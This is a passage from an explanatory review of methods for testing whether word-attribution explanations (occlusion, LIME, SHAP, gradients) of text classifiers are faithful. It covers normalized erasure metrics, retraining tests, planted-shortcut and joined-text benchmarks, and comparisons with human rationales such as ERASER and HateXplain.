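Besides a model's confidence, the way it distributes weight among features can affect the score of its explanations. Edin and colleagues show this with two additive models of four features, all of which are present. The first model gives the features weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and each model's weights are a perfect explanation of its output. But the explanation gets an AOPC comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second puts most of its weight on one feature.

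Interactions have a similar effect. The best possible comprehensiveness is 0.60 for a model that needs either feature of each pair and 0.925 for one that needs both. The limits also vary between trained classifiers. On short restaurant reviews, the highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and mediocre for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared AOPC scores between models without accounting for these different limits.

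Their remedy rescales each score by the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the words could achieve for that model and message:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

In the ten-word message, the limits are 0.095 and 0.815. The ranking that found only one insult then scores 0.06 on both comprehensiveness (where 1 is best) and sufficiency (where 0 is best).

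Edin and colleagues tested this on twelve classifiers, built on four small models from 2018 and 2019, with eight attribution methods. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same, to measure how much normalization changed each ranking. When they ranked the classifiers by comprehensiveness, the correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.93 on four datasets but was only 0.25 on the fifth, a collection of news articles. For sufficiency it ranged from 0.43 to 1. The ranking of attribution methods within a classifier changed less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. Edin and colleagues call this contrast consistent across all datasets, but for sufficiency on sentence pairs, normalization changed the order of the methods and not that of the classifiers.

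It makes sense that methods keep roughly the same order, because for a single message and classifier, normalization subtracts one constant and divides by another, which cannot reorder them. It can only change their averages over many messages, by giving some messages more weight.

Large differences between classifiers remained after normalization. DecompX, which uses a transformer's internal components, performed best on longer restaurant reviews, but its normalized comprehensiveness was 0.75 for one classifier and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second classifier fits the assumptions of attribution methods less well, but they have not tested this.

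Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. The words of a 12-word text can be deleted in 479 million possible orders. These involve only 4,096 different texts, but that number doubles with every extra word. For longer texts, the paper uses a beam search, which builds up the order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. With five candidates, a 100-word text takes about 50,000 queries, or a minute on a fast processor for a BERT-sized classifier. According to the paper, the time grows in proportion to model size, so a guard model with 8 billion parameters would need more than an hour for each such message. The news articles were shorter but required 1,000 candidates, or about 1.4 million queries for a typical article.

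Tropeano and colleagues' formulas do not normalize for this, although pruning produces a new model each time. Some of the drops they report may therefore reflect changes in how many tokens the model uses or how it combines them. Normalized scores would be needed to tell whether LIME had become less accurate.

### Tests that favour their own method

If the test removes words in the same way as occlusion does, the formulas above make the comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale equal to that word's occlusion value. No other attribution method can then choose a single word with higher comprehensiveness than the one occlusion ranks first. This follows from the definitions, so it isn't evidence that occlusion is a good explanation.

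In longer rationales, words can interact, so occlusion no longer automatically scores highest. The same difficulty remains, because the beam search that finds the highest possible AOPC is itself an attribution method, and AOPC would rank it as the most faithful one available. Edin and colleagues note the objection that erasure metrics may partly measure how similar an attribution method is to the metric.

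Whether a method and the test replace words in the same way can therefore affect which method wins, as Pham and colleagues found for BERT's replacements. Atanasova and colleagues computed occlusion by replacing words with zeros but tested it with a mask token, which may have put occlusion at a disadvantage. Edin and colleagues used the same token for occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and the test. DecompX's win on the longer reviews is more impressive because the methods it beat had the advantage of matching the test.

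Circularity does little harm when a user only wants to know which word to delete. It is a more serious problem when the test is used to compare occlusion with gradients, because the choice of test can determine in advance which method scores higher. A simple precaution is to run the test under two removal rules, such as deletion and masking, and to trust only the rankings that hold under both. This doubles the number of queries, and it does not help if the classifier is unreliable on both kinds of altered text.

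### Lost evidence and damaged text

The score may also fall because the altered text is off-distribution, meaning unlike the classifier's training data. A test may then mix the effect of losing a word with the effect of an unfamiliar input. Edin and colleagues trace this objection to several papers, including one by Hase, Xie and Bansal from 2021.

Suppose a classifier gives a ten-word message a score of 0.95, and the score falls to 0.40 when a tester deletes the three highlighted words. Comprehensiveness, the size of the drop, is 0.55, which looks good. But if deleting three other words at random lowers the score to 0.45 on average, most of the drop has little to do with which words were deleted. Comparing against random words takes only a few more queries, and Atanasova and colleagues included this comparison. The control is imperfect because deleting "never" and "hurt" damages a sentence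 in different ways from deleting "the" and "very".

Sufficiency is more prone to the problem than comprehensiveness. If the rationale is two words of a 20-word message, the comprehensiveness test removes those two words and the sufficiency test removes the other 18. Atanasova and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues in which models stayed confident after losing most of their input, even when the remaining words looked like nonsense to people. A good sufficiency score may therefore show only that the classifier is overconfident on fragments.

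Edin and colleagues, however, argue that it should not matter for faithfulness whether an altered text looks like nonsense to people. The score for a fragment still shows how the classifier behaves, which is useful to anyone whose users might send such fragments. But using these scores is a problem when the attribution is supposed to explain how the classifier treats ordinary messages.

### Retraining after removal

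Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to try to separate the two effects. The tester computes attributions for the whole dataset, removes the highest-scored words from every text, and trains a new classifier on what is left. Because the new classifier was trained on texts with gaps, poor performance probably means that the removed words carried information.

Redundancy is a problem here too. Suppose every toxic message in the training data contains both insults, and the attributions assign all the importance to A. A classifier retrained without A can learn to use B and perform as well as before. The test would count A as unimportant even if the original classifier had relied on it completely. Madsen and co-authors proposed a recursive version for text in 2022. It removes a few words, retrains, computes new attributions with the new classifier, and repeats. Once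 A is gone, B should get a high attribution and be removed in the next round.

The test requires a lot of computation. With nine levels of removal and five training runs at each, the tester has to train 45 classifiers for every attribution method. The tester also needs attributions for the training data. For the 549,367 sentence pairs that Atanasova and colleagues used, each about as long as a short message, occlusion alone would take over 15 million queries. An outside auditor without the training data cannot run the test.

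Retraining also means that ROAR tests a new classifier. It shows whether the removed words were useful to a classifier that had to learn without them, but the aim was to find out what the existing classifier relies on. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model, and their framework covers tests of a fixed one. ROAR is better suited to comparing attribution methods in general than to checking the explanation of a particular decision.

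### Making masks familiar

A developer can train one classifier to handle missing words instead of training a new one for every test. Madsen and co-authors did this in 2024 by including masked text when they fine-tuned a model for its task. The same classifier can then be used for prediction, attribution and testing, and each test needs only ordinary queries. Occlusion with a mask token should benefit the most, since both the attribution and the test now use inputs like those in the classifier's training data. However, both still remove words in the same way, so the test remains circular.

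Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea from fine-tuning to the initial training, and build it into a definition of faithfulness with two conditions:

1. Agreement: the attribution predicts the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, to within a tolerance $\xi$.
2. Validity: the model's training has prepared it for the altered inputs.

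Agreement requires $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$ for every perturbation in the set, where $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change the attribution predicts. By this definition, ordinary occlusion and SHAP usually fail on validity, because they replace words with blanks or placeholders unlike the text the model was trained on.

The definition improves on a bare comprehensiveness score because the author of an attribution must state which changes the attribution should predict and how accurately. It also shows that familiar masks are not enough. If the set contains only single deletions, occlusion satisfies agreement perfectly, because its values are the effects of those deletions. If the set also includes deleting both insults, occlusion predicts a drop of 0.10 for that deletion, but the actual drop is 0.90. Shapley values predict that drop correctly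 but are wrong by 0.40 for each single deletion. The best compromise assigns about 0.32 to each insult, which is wrong by 0.27 in all three cases. No list with one number per word can have a smaller maximum error, however the developer trains the classifier to handle masks.

Validity is harder to judge. A classifier trained on masked text may still not handle it sensibly, and Sridhar and colleagues found missingness bias in a language model even after this kind of training. Requiring such training can also be too strict. "I would hurt you", the earlier message without "never", is an ordinary sentence, so its score is informative even if the classifier was not trained on deletions. Outsiders also usually cannot check what a commercial classifier was trained on.

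Madsen and colleagues have an interest in the definition because they are presenting a model designed to meet it. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, with anything from none to all of the text masked, so inputs with any proportion of words masked resemble its training data. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That figure covers the whole design, which also routes predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts, so it does not isolate the effect of masking. The four interpretability measures they track as the models grow all concern the concepts, and are no evidence that the attributions to input words are accurate. Steerling-8B generates text, so a classifier built on it would still need to be trained to label texts with missing words.

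### When the metrics disagree

Even with all these faults repaired, different metrics could prefer different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a constructed score for an input of four features. The table gives their three attributions and results, divided by a constant so that the score is a probability:

| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
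|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each metric ranks a different attribution first, so any two of the metrics rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the result does not depend on effects such as one word cancelling another.

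The first attribution is the list of occlusion values. It has zero infidelity because this version of the test deletes one feature at a time, but it ranks last on the other two metrics. Deleting feature 1 alone has by far the largest effect, but keeping just features 1 and 2 gives a score of only 0.05.

A proof that disagreement is possible does not show how common it is, and the score is an invented function, not a trained text classifier. Shanklin and colleagues give a simpler, less contrived example from consumer credit, in which a lender must tell a rejected applicant the two main reasons. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so the two largest values belong to late payments and enquiries.

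Removing late payments and enquiries, the Shapley pair, lowers the score by 5.5. Removing late payments and the short history lowers it by 7, so that pair has better comprehensiveness. The Shapley pair has better sufficiency, because on its own it keeps 5.5 of the total 9.5, while late payments and the short history keep only 3. A moderation classifier could easily have the same structure, with two words that are offensive only together and two others that each raise the score a little.

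The choice of metric matters more because attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey add that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

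Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did well in a 2022 comparison of six metrics by Chan and colleagues, which is why Tropeano and colleagues chose them. Shanklin and colleagues describe that comparison as measuring how often each metric rates faithful explanations as better than random ones. A metric can do well on such a test and still be unreliable for choosing between two reasonable explanations, which is harder and more common.

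Shanklin and colleagues do not think better measurement will resolve the disagreement. They argue that an attribution has no definite meaning until someone specifies what claim it is meant to support, and that each metric tests a different claim. Comprehensiveness tests whether the decision depended on the highlighted words, sufficiency tests whether those words were enough to produce it, and infidelity tests whether the scores can be used to predict the effects of deletions. They suggest that the reasons given to the applicant who wants to correct an error in her credit record should include factors whose correction would make a large difference. That favours a removal test, but they stop short of recommending one because removal gives no credit to either of two redundant factors.

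If a moderation notice tells a user that her post was blocked because of two words, she will probably assume that it would be published without them. A developer can test this by deleting both words and checking whether the classifier still blocks the post. If the highlights are meant to show a reviewer that the highlighted passage is a violation by itself, sufficiency is more relevant, along with a check that the classifier does not flag arbitrary fragments just as readily.

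## Testing attributions where the right answer is known

Experimenters can avoid the circularity of erasure tests by building a case where they already know what the classifier relies on, then checking whether the attribution matches.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show why tests with a known answer would help. They used four common methods to explain a BERT classifier's decision about a film review. One gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, while LIME and another gradient method gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on famous names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

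### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that a classifier learns from its training data and that fails on slightly different data. For instance, earlier research found that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignored the text if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts of their own:

1. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert made-up tokens at random positions, and label each copy according to the shortcut. Add the copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
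2. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
3. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
4. Compute attributions for the first classifier on these texts, and count how often the planted tokens come out on top.

The third step establishes that the planted tokens are the right answer, because they were the only useful evidence for the label. Classifiers trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the new texts correctly, while those trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly.

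The researchers used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token decides the label, with "#0" for class 0 and "#1" for class 1. In the second, these tokens count only if the text also contains a third made-up token, the context token. In the third, the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first decides the label. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that no token would decide the label by itself.

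They measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that rank at the top of the list. If the shortcut has two tokens and only one is in the top two, precision is 0.5. A random ranking gets 0.1 or less. The only perturbation-based method in the study was LIME, which fits an additive function to the classifier's scores for random incomplete versions of the text. These are some of the results for BERT, with 3,000 incomplete versions per text for LIME:

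| Texts | Shortcut | LIME, unknown-word token | LIME, deletion | Gradient, norm |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Short review excerpts | One token | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| | Token in context | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| | Ordered pair | 0.77 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Full film reviews | One token | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| | Token in context | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| | Ordered pair | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | One token | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
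| | Token in context | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| | Ordered pair | 0.78 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

LIME almost always found the token when a single one decided the label, but it often missed one when two decided it together. It did worst on toxicity with a context token, where its top two included, on average, only 1.2 of the two tokens. A developer who saw only one of them highlighted might conclude that it decides the label alone.

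More queries would not have fixed LIME's low precision for tokens in context. Increasing the number of incomplete versions per comment from 100 to 3,000 raised its precision on toxicity from 0.67 to 1.00 for single tokens, but only from 0.54 to 0.59 for tokens in context. LIME's additive function is not an obvious cause either, since it should split the effect of a pair of tokens about equally, which would still rank both above words that have no effect.

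Another possibility is that LIME was right about the missing token. Finding both planted tokens meant going down to 77th place in its ranking on average, so the second token was often near the bottom, where LIME puts evidence against the label. Only 9% of the original comments were toxic, compared with about half of those with the planted pair, so BERT may have treated the context token by itself as a slight sign of toxicity. In a comment that the pair marks as harmless, the context token should then get a negative score, which the test counts as an error. The gradient norm has no sign, so this would not affect it. I can't confirm this explanation from the published numbers, but it points to a gap in the design. The experimenter knows which tokens decide the label but not what score each one should get.

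Bastings and colleagues did rule out a related problem, which is that a planted token meaning "harmless" can change little in a comment that is already harmless. They repeated the test with tokens that contradicted the original label and got very similar results.

Rankings of methods also changed with the type of network. On an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word, the norm of the gradient scored 0.50 to 0.56 for two-token shortcuts, while LIME with the unknown-word token scored 0.66 to 0.85. Taking the mean of the gradient instead of its norm, which also made a large difference in the comparison by Atanasova and colleagues, reduced its precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Each result comes from a single training run, so small gaps mean little.

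Real cues are rarely as clear as a planted token, which appears only where it was inserted and predicts the label perfectly. In the dataset from Dixon and colleagues, for example, "gay" only partly predicted toxicity. A classifier that learns from such data probably gives "gay" some weight and spreads the rest over many other words. A method that can't find a single planted token is useless for finding shortcuts, but a method that can might still miss a cue like "gay".

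### Joined texts

One can also test attributions on natural text where the location of the evidence is known. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them in groups of ten. A classifier then labelled each joined text. If it chose "positive", for example, the word with the highest attribution should come from a positive review. Each text where this happens counts as a hit, and an attribution method's accuracy is its share of hits. This test, called the "pointing game", is borrowed from computer vision.

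The study used Yelp reviews with two classes and newsgroup posts with twenty, and trained five networks on each. All five predate transformers, so the numbers are history. But the study is useful because it included occlusion, both by deleting words and by replacing them with an empty placeholder. It also included LIMSSE, a version of LIME that shows the classifier random snippets of one to six consecutive words. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the five networks:

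| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Occlusion, one word deleted | 0.61–0.87 | 0.54–0.82 |
| Occlusion, one word replaced | 0.61–0.84 | 0.60–0.82 |
| Occlusion, seven words deleted | 0.70–0.92 | 0.77–0.84 |
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 |

On one of the networks for Yelp reviews, deleting single words scored 0.61, worse than the 0.66 from choosing a word at random. The likely reason is redundancy, since a joined text can contain several positive sentences, much like the message with two insults. Deleting seven neighbouring words at a time helped.

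The occlusion values still correctly describe single deletions, but the pointing game tests for evidence in general by requiring the top word to be on the right side of the argument. It therefore also has a built-in bias, though a less direct one than an erasure test has.

The location of the evidence is also less certain than with planted tokens. A positive review may contain a negative sentence and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. Poerner and colleagues accept that the accuracies are therefore unreliable as absolute numbers but argue that comparisons between methods are still valid.

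Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, extend the idea from the top word to the whole list. They build a "mosaic" of two or four texts, half of them from the class to be explained. Positive attributions should fall on those texts and negative ones on the others. Let $p_i$ be the sum of the positive attributions in text $i$, divided by its length, and let $q_i$ be the same for the sizes of the negative ones. If $C$ is the set of texts from the class to be explained, then

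$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} p_i + \sum_{i \notin C} q_i}{\sum_i (p_i + q_i)}$$

The formula printed in the paper keeps the minus signs on negative attributions, presumably by mistake, because the result would then not be a proportion.

Suppose a mosaic joins a positive and a negative sentence of four words each, and the explained class is "positive". In the positive sentence, the positive attributions total 0.60 and the negative ones total 0.04 in absolute value. In the negative sentence, these totals are 0.08 and 0.36. Dividing each total by four, the number of words in each sentence, gives 0.15, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09, so the score is (0.15 + 0.09) / 0.27, or 0.89. Random attributions score about 0.5.

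Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers for short review excerpts, full reviews and emotions in tweets. LIME, again the only perturbation-based method, scored 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85. Integrated Gradients scored 0.92, 0.83 and 0.94. The other four were close to 0.5, including Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. Mariotti and colleagues warn that LIME often gave inconsistent attributions when they ran it again on the same text.

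A classifier trained on single texts may behave oddly when given four at once. To check this, the researchers filled every slot of a mosaic with the same sentence and compared the rankings of its words between slots. The rankings overlapped by about 0.9 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also computed attributions for a network with random weights, and the score fell from 0.91 to 0.51, as it should. Both checks used Integrated Gradients, so they provide less evidence about LIME.

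These checks leave two weaknesses in the test. It measures only which text the attributions fall on, so a method that put all its weight on the word "the" in the positive sentence would get a perfect score. The mosaics also include only texts that the classifier labels correctly. This makes the location of the evidence more certain, but it leaves out the classifier's mistakes, which developers and moderators most often need to explain.

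### Texts with nothing to find

The opposite design removes all evidence. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset used only full stops and commas, another used "table", "the" and full stops, and the third used a set of different punctuation marks in random order. The classifiers could not learn anything general and performed at chance level. If an attribution method still consistently ranks the first token or the full stop as most important, the method itself seems to be biased.

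The study compared BERT with ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind, and trained each ten times per dataset. It included two perturbation-based methods, LIME and the partition explainer from the SHAP library, as well as four gradient methods. For each method, Kamp and colleagues counted where the top token fell and measured how far the counts were from an even spread. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 for an even spread and higher for stronger preferences, up to a maximum of 1. These are averages over the three datasets:

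| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Kind of token, BERT | Kind of token, ModernBERT |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Partition explainer | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Simple gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Both perturbation-based methods had weaker preferences than the simple gradient. The preferences differed between training runs by more than chance alone could explain, according to a statistical test.

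The source of the preferences is harder to identify. Even a classifier trained on random labels may respond more to the first token than to the tenth, and an attribution that favours the first token would then be faithful. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines the preferences of the model with those of the method. They argue that at least some methods must add a bias because different methods disagree about the same classifier. But two methods can disagree and both be right if they measure different quantities, as occlusion and Shapley values do. One could test the classifier directly by changing the token at each position in many texts and checking whether its score moves more for the preferred position.

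The ranking also leaves out the sizes of the attributions. A high rank for full stops counts just as much when all 20 attributions are close to zero, even though a user who saw the numbers would not be misled.

Kamp and colleagues used the same classifiers to test the erasure metrics. On the punctuation data, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every method, including the simple gradient, which had the strongest preferences overall. They conclude that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't detect such biases when a model has failed to learn its task. However, they measured the change in the probability of the correct label, and the labels were random. Increases and decreases would mostly cancel in the average even if single deletions had large effects, so the near-zero results are weak evidence about the metrics.

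A second experiment used real sentences. The classifiers had to recognise texts about cause and effect, each made up of three sentences from the same class. Every set of three appeared in all six possible orders, so without a preference for position the top word should fall equally often in the first, second and third sentence. The classifiers learned this task almost perfectly. On ModernBERT, for texts that described causes, LIME's distance from an even spread was 0.01 and the partition explainer's was 0.11. BERT's attributions slightly favoured the last sentence. BERT itself may rely more on that sentence, since reordering the sentences balances their content but doesn't remove the model's own preference for position.

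### Interventions on internal features

Researchers with access to a network's internal state can change part of it and observe the effect. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is called a feature and ideally stands for one recognisable concept.

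They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a review's sentiment from these features, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

SHAP's estimates of how much a feature matters had modest rank correlations with the intervention results, 0.26 and 0.28 for the two probes. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically different from zero. For the second probe, SHAP and the gradient methods agreed much more closely with one another (0.42 to 0.80), so agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are faithful.

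I think the result on direction is mostly a product of averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For their linear probe, the average for feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j \left( \bar{x}_j - \mu_j \right)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight for the feature, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over the 2,000 sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews. The difference in brackets is therefore sampling error, and it is a matter of chance whether it is positive or negative. The sign of $\Phi_j$ would be close to random even if the probe described GPT-2 perfectly. The weight $w_j$ by itself had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect.

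SHAP values for individual sentences are a fairer test than averaged values. Among features active in the sentence, the correlation between SHAP value and the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other. Both correlations are low, but the individual values did better than the averaged ones, which tended to give the wrong direction in this test.

The researchers also built 100 pairs of sentences for each of two known edits, deleting the only sentiment word in a sentence and adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They then tested whether SHAP picked out the features that the edit had changed. It scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Xie and Al-Moubayed take this to mean that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. A simpler possible explanation is that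 they read the features at the last token of the sentence, and the added word was always right next to it, while the deleted word could be anywhere.

This study provides little evidence about attributions to words. A feature is not a word, and one word can affect many features. SHAP explained the probes, but the interventions measured GPT-2's choice of words, so a mismatch may mean only that a probe uses the features differently from GPT-2. For the linear probe, the SHAP values are exact and describe the probe correctly by definition. The software calculated the SHAP values from the probes' weights and internal workings, whereas perturbation-based methods for text must handle missing words and work with limited queries.

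### Different cues, different winners

The best method in one of these tests can fail in another, even within the same study. Poerner and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the verb depends on "link", so that word should get the highest attribution. Replacing single words with a placeholder found the subject in 85% to 91% of the correctly predicted cases. LIMSSE, which did best on joined texts, found it in only 62% to 67%, about as often as choosing the word before the verb. In the example, LIMSSE chose "editor". Its snippets are at most six words long, so they can't capture how a distant subject controls the verb.

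The gradient norm is also unstable across tests. It was the best method for planted shortcuts in BERT, but on joined Yelp reviews it was close to random for most of the older networks. It can find a planted token because the classifier is sensitive to that token, whatever the direction of the effect. A joined text contains evidence for both classes, and a method without signs can't separate the evidence for one class from the evidence for the other.

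The two-token shortcuts and the verb test are probably more relevant to content moderation than single planted tokens, because the meaning of words such as "kill" depends on context. LIME and its variant also did worse in these tests. Occlusion did well on verbs, but only Poerner and colleagues included it, and only on networks older than BERT. Only Kamp and colleagues included a perturbation-based estimate of Shapley values, and they tested it for biases rather than for the right answer. Most of the evidence from these studies is therefore about LIME.

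Bastings and colleagues intended their procedure for developers, who can plant the kind of cue they suspect in a copy of their own training data and see which method finds it. This tells them more than a published ranking would, but it requires retraining the classifier. An outside auditor can't retrain the classifier, but joined texts require only queries, so she could use them to test an attribution method on a commercial service before trusting the method's highlights.

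## Plausibility as agreement with people and usefulness to them

An experimenter who plants tokens or joins texts knows where an attribution ought to point. Nobody knows this for ordinary messages, so researchers often measure plausibility instead, by comparing the attribution with the words that people would mark. Other researchers show the attributions to people and test whether the attributions help them do a task better.

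### Comparing an attribution with a human rationale

Researchers collect human rationales by asking people to highlight the words that justify a text's label. They then usually compare those words with the attribution's top-scored words, taking as many of these as people highlight on average.

Token F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the attribution's words that people marked, with recall $R$, the share of the marked words that the attribution found:

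$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Overlap F1, also called IOU F1, compares spans, which are unbroken runs of words. It divides the number of words that two spans share by the number they cover together, counts a match if the result is more than 0.5, and calculates F1 from the matches. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) uses the whole ranking instead of a fixed number of words. One way to calculate it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each marked word.

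The invented classifier flags the message "The gay comedian told awful jokes" because of "gay". Suppose a person who has to justify the label marks "awful jokes". The occlusion values rank "gay" first, "awful" second and "jokes" last. A false list gives 0.58 to "awful", 0.06 to "jokes", 0.04 to "gay" and nothing to the other words.

| | Occlusion values | False list |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Top two words | gay, awful | awful, jokes |
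| Token F1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Overlap F1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| AUPRC | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The occlusion values identify one of the two marked words, so precision and recall are both 0.5. The span "awful" covers exactly half of "awful jokes", which falls just short of a match. The marked words rank second and sixth, where precision is 1/2 and 2/6, so average precision is 0.42. Ranking the six words at random would give 0.53 on average. The occlusion list therefore scores below chance on average precision even though it describes the classifier correctly, while the false list gets perfect scores.

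### The ERASER datasets

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven datasets with human rationales into a common format. The smallest has 2,000 film reviews and the largest about 945,000 sentence pairs. For six of the datasets, it reports agreement between people on what to highlight, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the highest comes from only 24 documents and three of the others compare each annotator with a majority that includes the annotator's own vote.

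Instructions also affect what people mark. In the sentence-pair data, if the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, annotators could highlight words only in the second. A classifier that compares the two sentences relies on both, so a correct attribution would score lower for any weight it gave the first. Other rationales contain enough evidence for the label but not all of it, since a person can stop after finding one clearly negative sentence in a long review. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive rationales for part of the data.

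They compared LIME with attention weights, simple gradients and random scores, mostly on classifiers built on BERT. These are the results for LIME and attention on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | AUPRC, attention | AUPRC, LIME | AUPRC, random | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, LIME |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
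| Commonsense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 |

Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six. On the commonsense questions, LIME agreed with people less than random scores did, yet deleting the words it ranked highest lowered the classifier's score the most. LIME has some advantage in these erasure tests because it also works by removing words.

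### HateXplain

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard dataset for content moderation. It contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the final label. Their agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. All three chose different labels for 919 posts.

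Two or three people then highlighted the words that justified the majority's label in each hateful or offensive post, marking about 5.5 tokens on average. They were not always the people who had chosen the label, so some rationales are one person's guess at another's reasons. Normal posts have no rationales, so the dataset can't be used to check the explanation of a false alarm, which is often the decision a developer most wants to understand.

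The labels are also unreliable. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed the 597 of 1,922 test posts for which a new model's prediction differed from the label. They judged 335 of them (17% of the test set) problematic, including posts labelled normal that contained derogatory language about a group. They did not review the posts for which the prediction matched the label.

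Mathew and colleagues trained some classifiers on the labels alone and others on the human highlights as well. The highlights taught these classifiers where to direct their attention. The faithfulness scores below are for the top five tokens:

| Classifier | Attribution | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Recurrent network | Attention | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
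| Recurrent network, trained on highlights | Attention | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.468 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, trained on highlights | LIME | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

Training on highlights made the recurrent network's attention match human judgement much more closely, but its comprehensiveness hardly changed and its sufficiency got slightly worse. With BERT, the same training made LIME's attributions match human judgement slightly less, while both faithfulness scores improved. Each pair of rows compares two different classifiers, so small differences in the faithfulness scores mean little.

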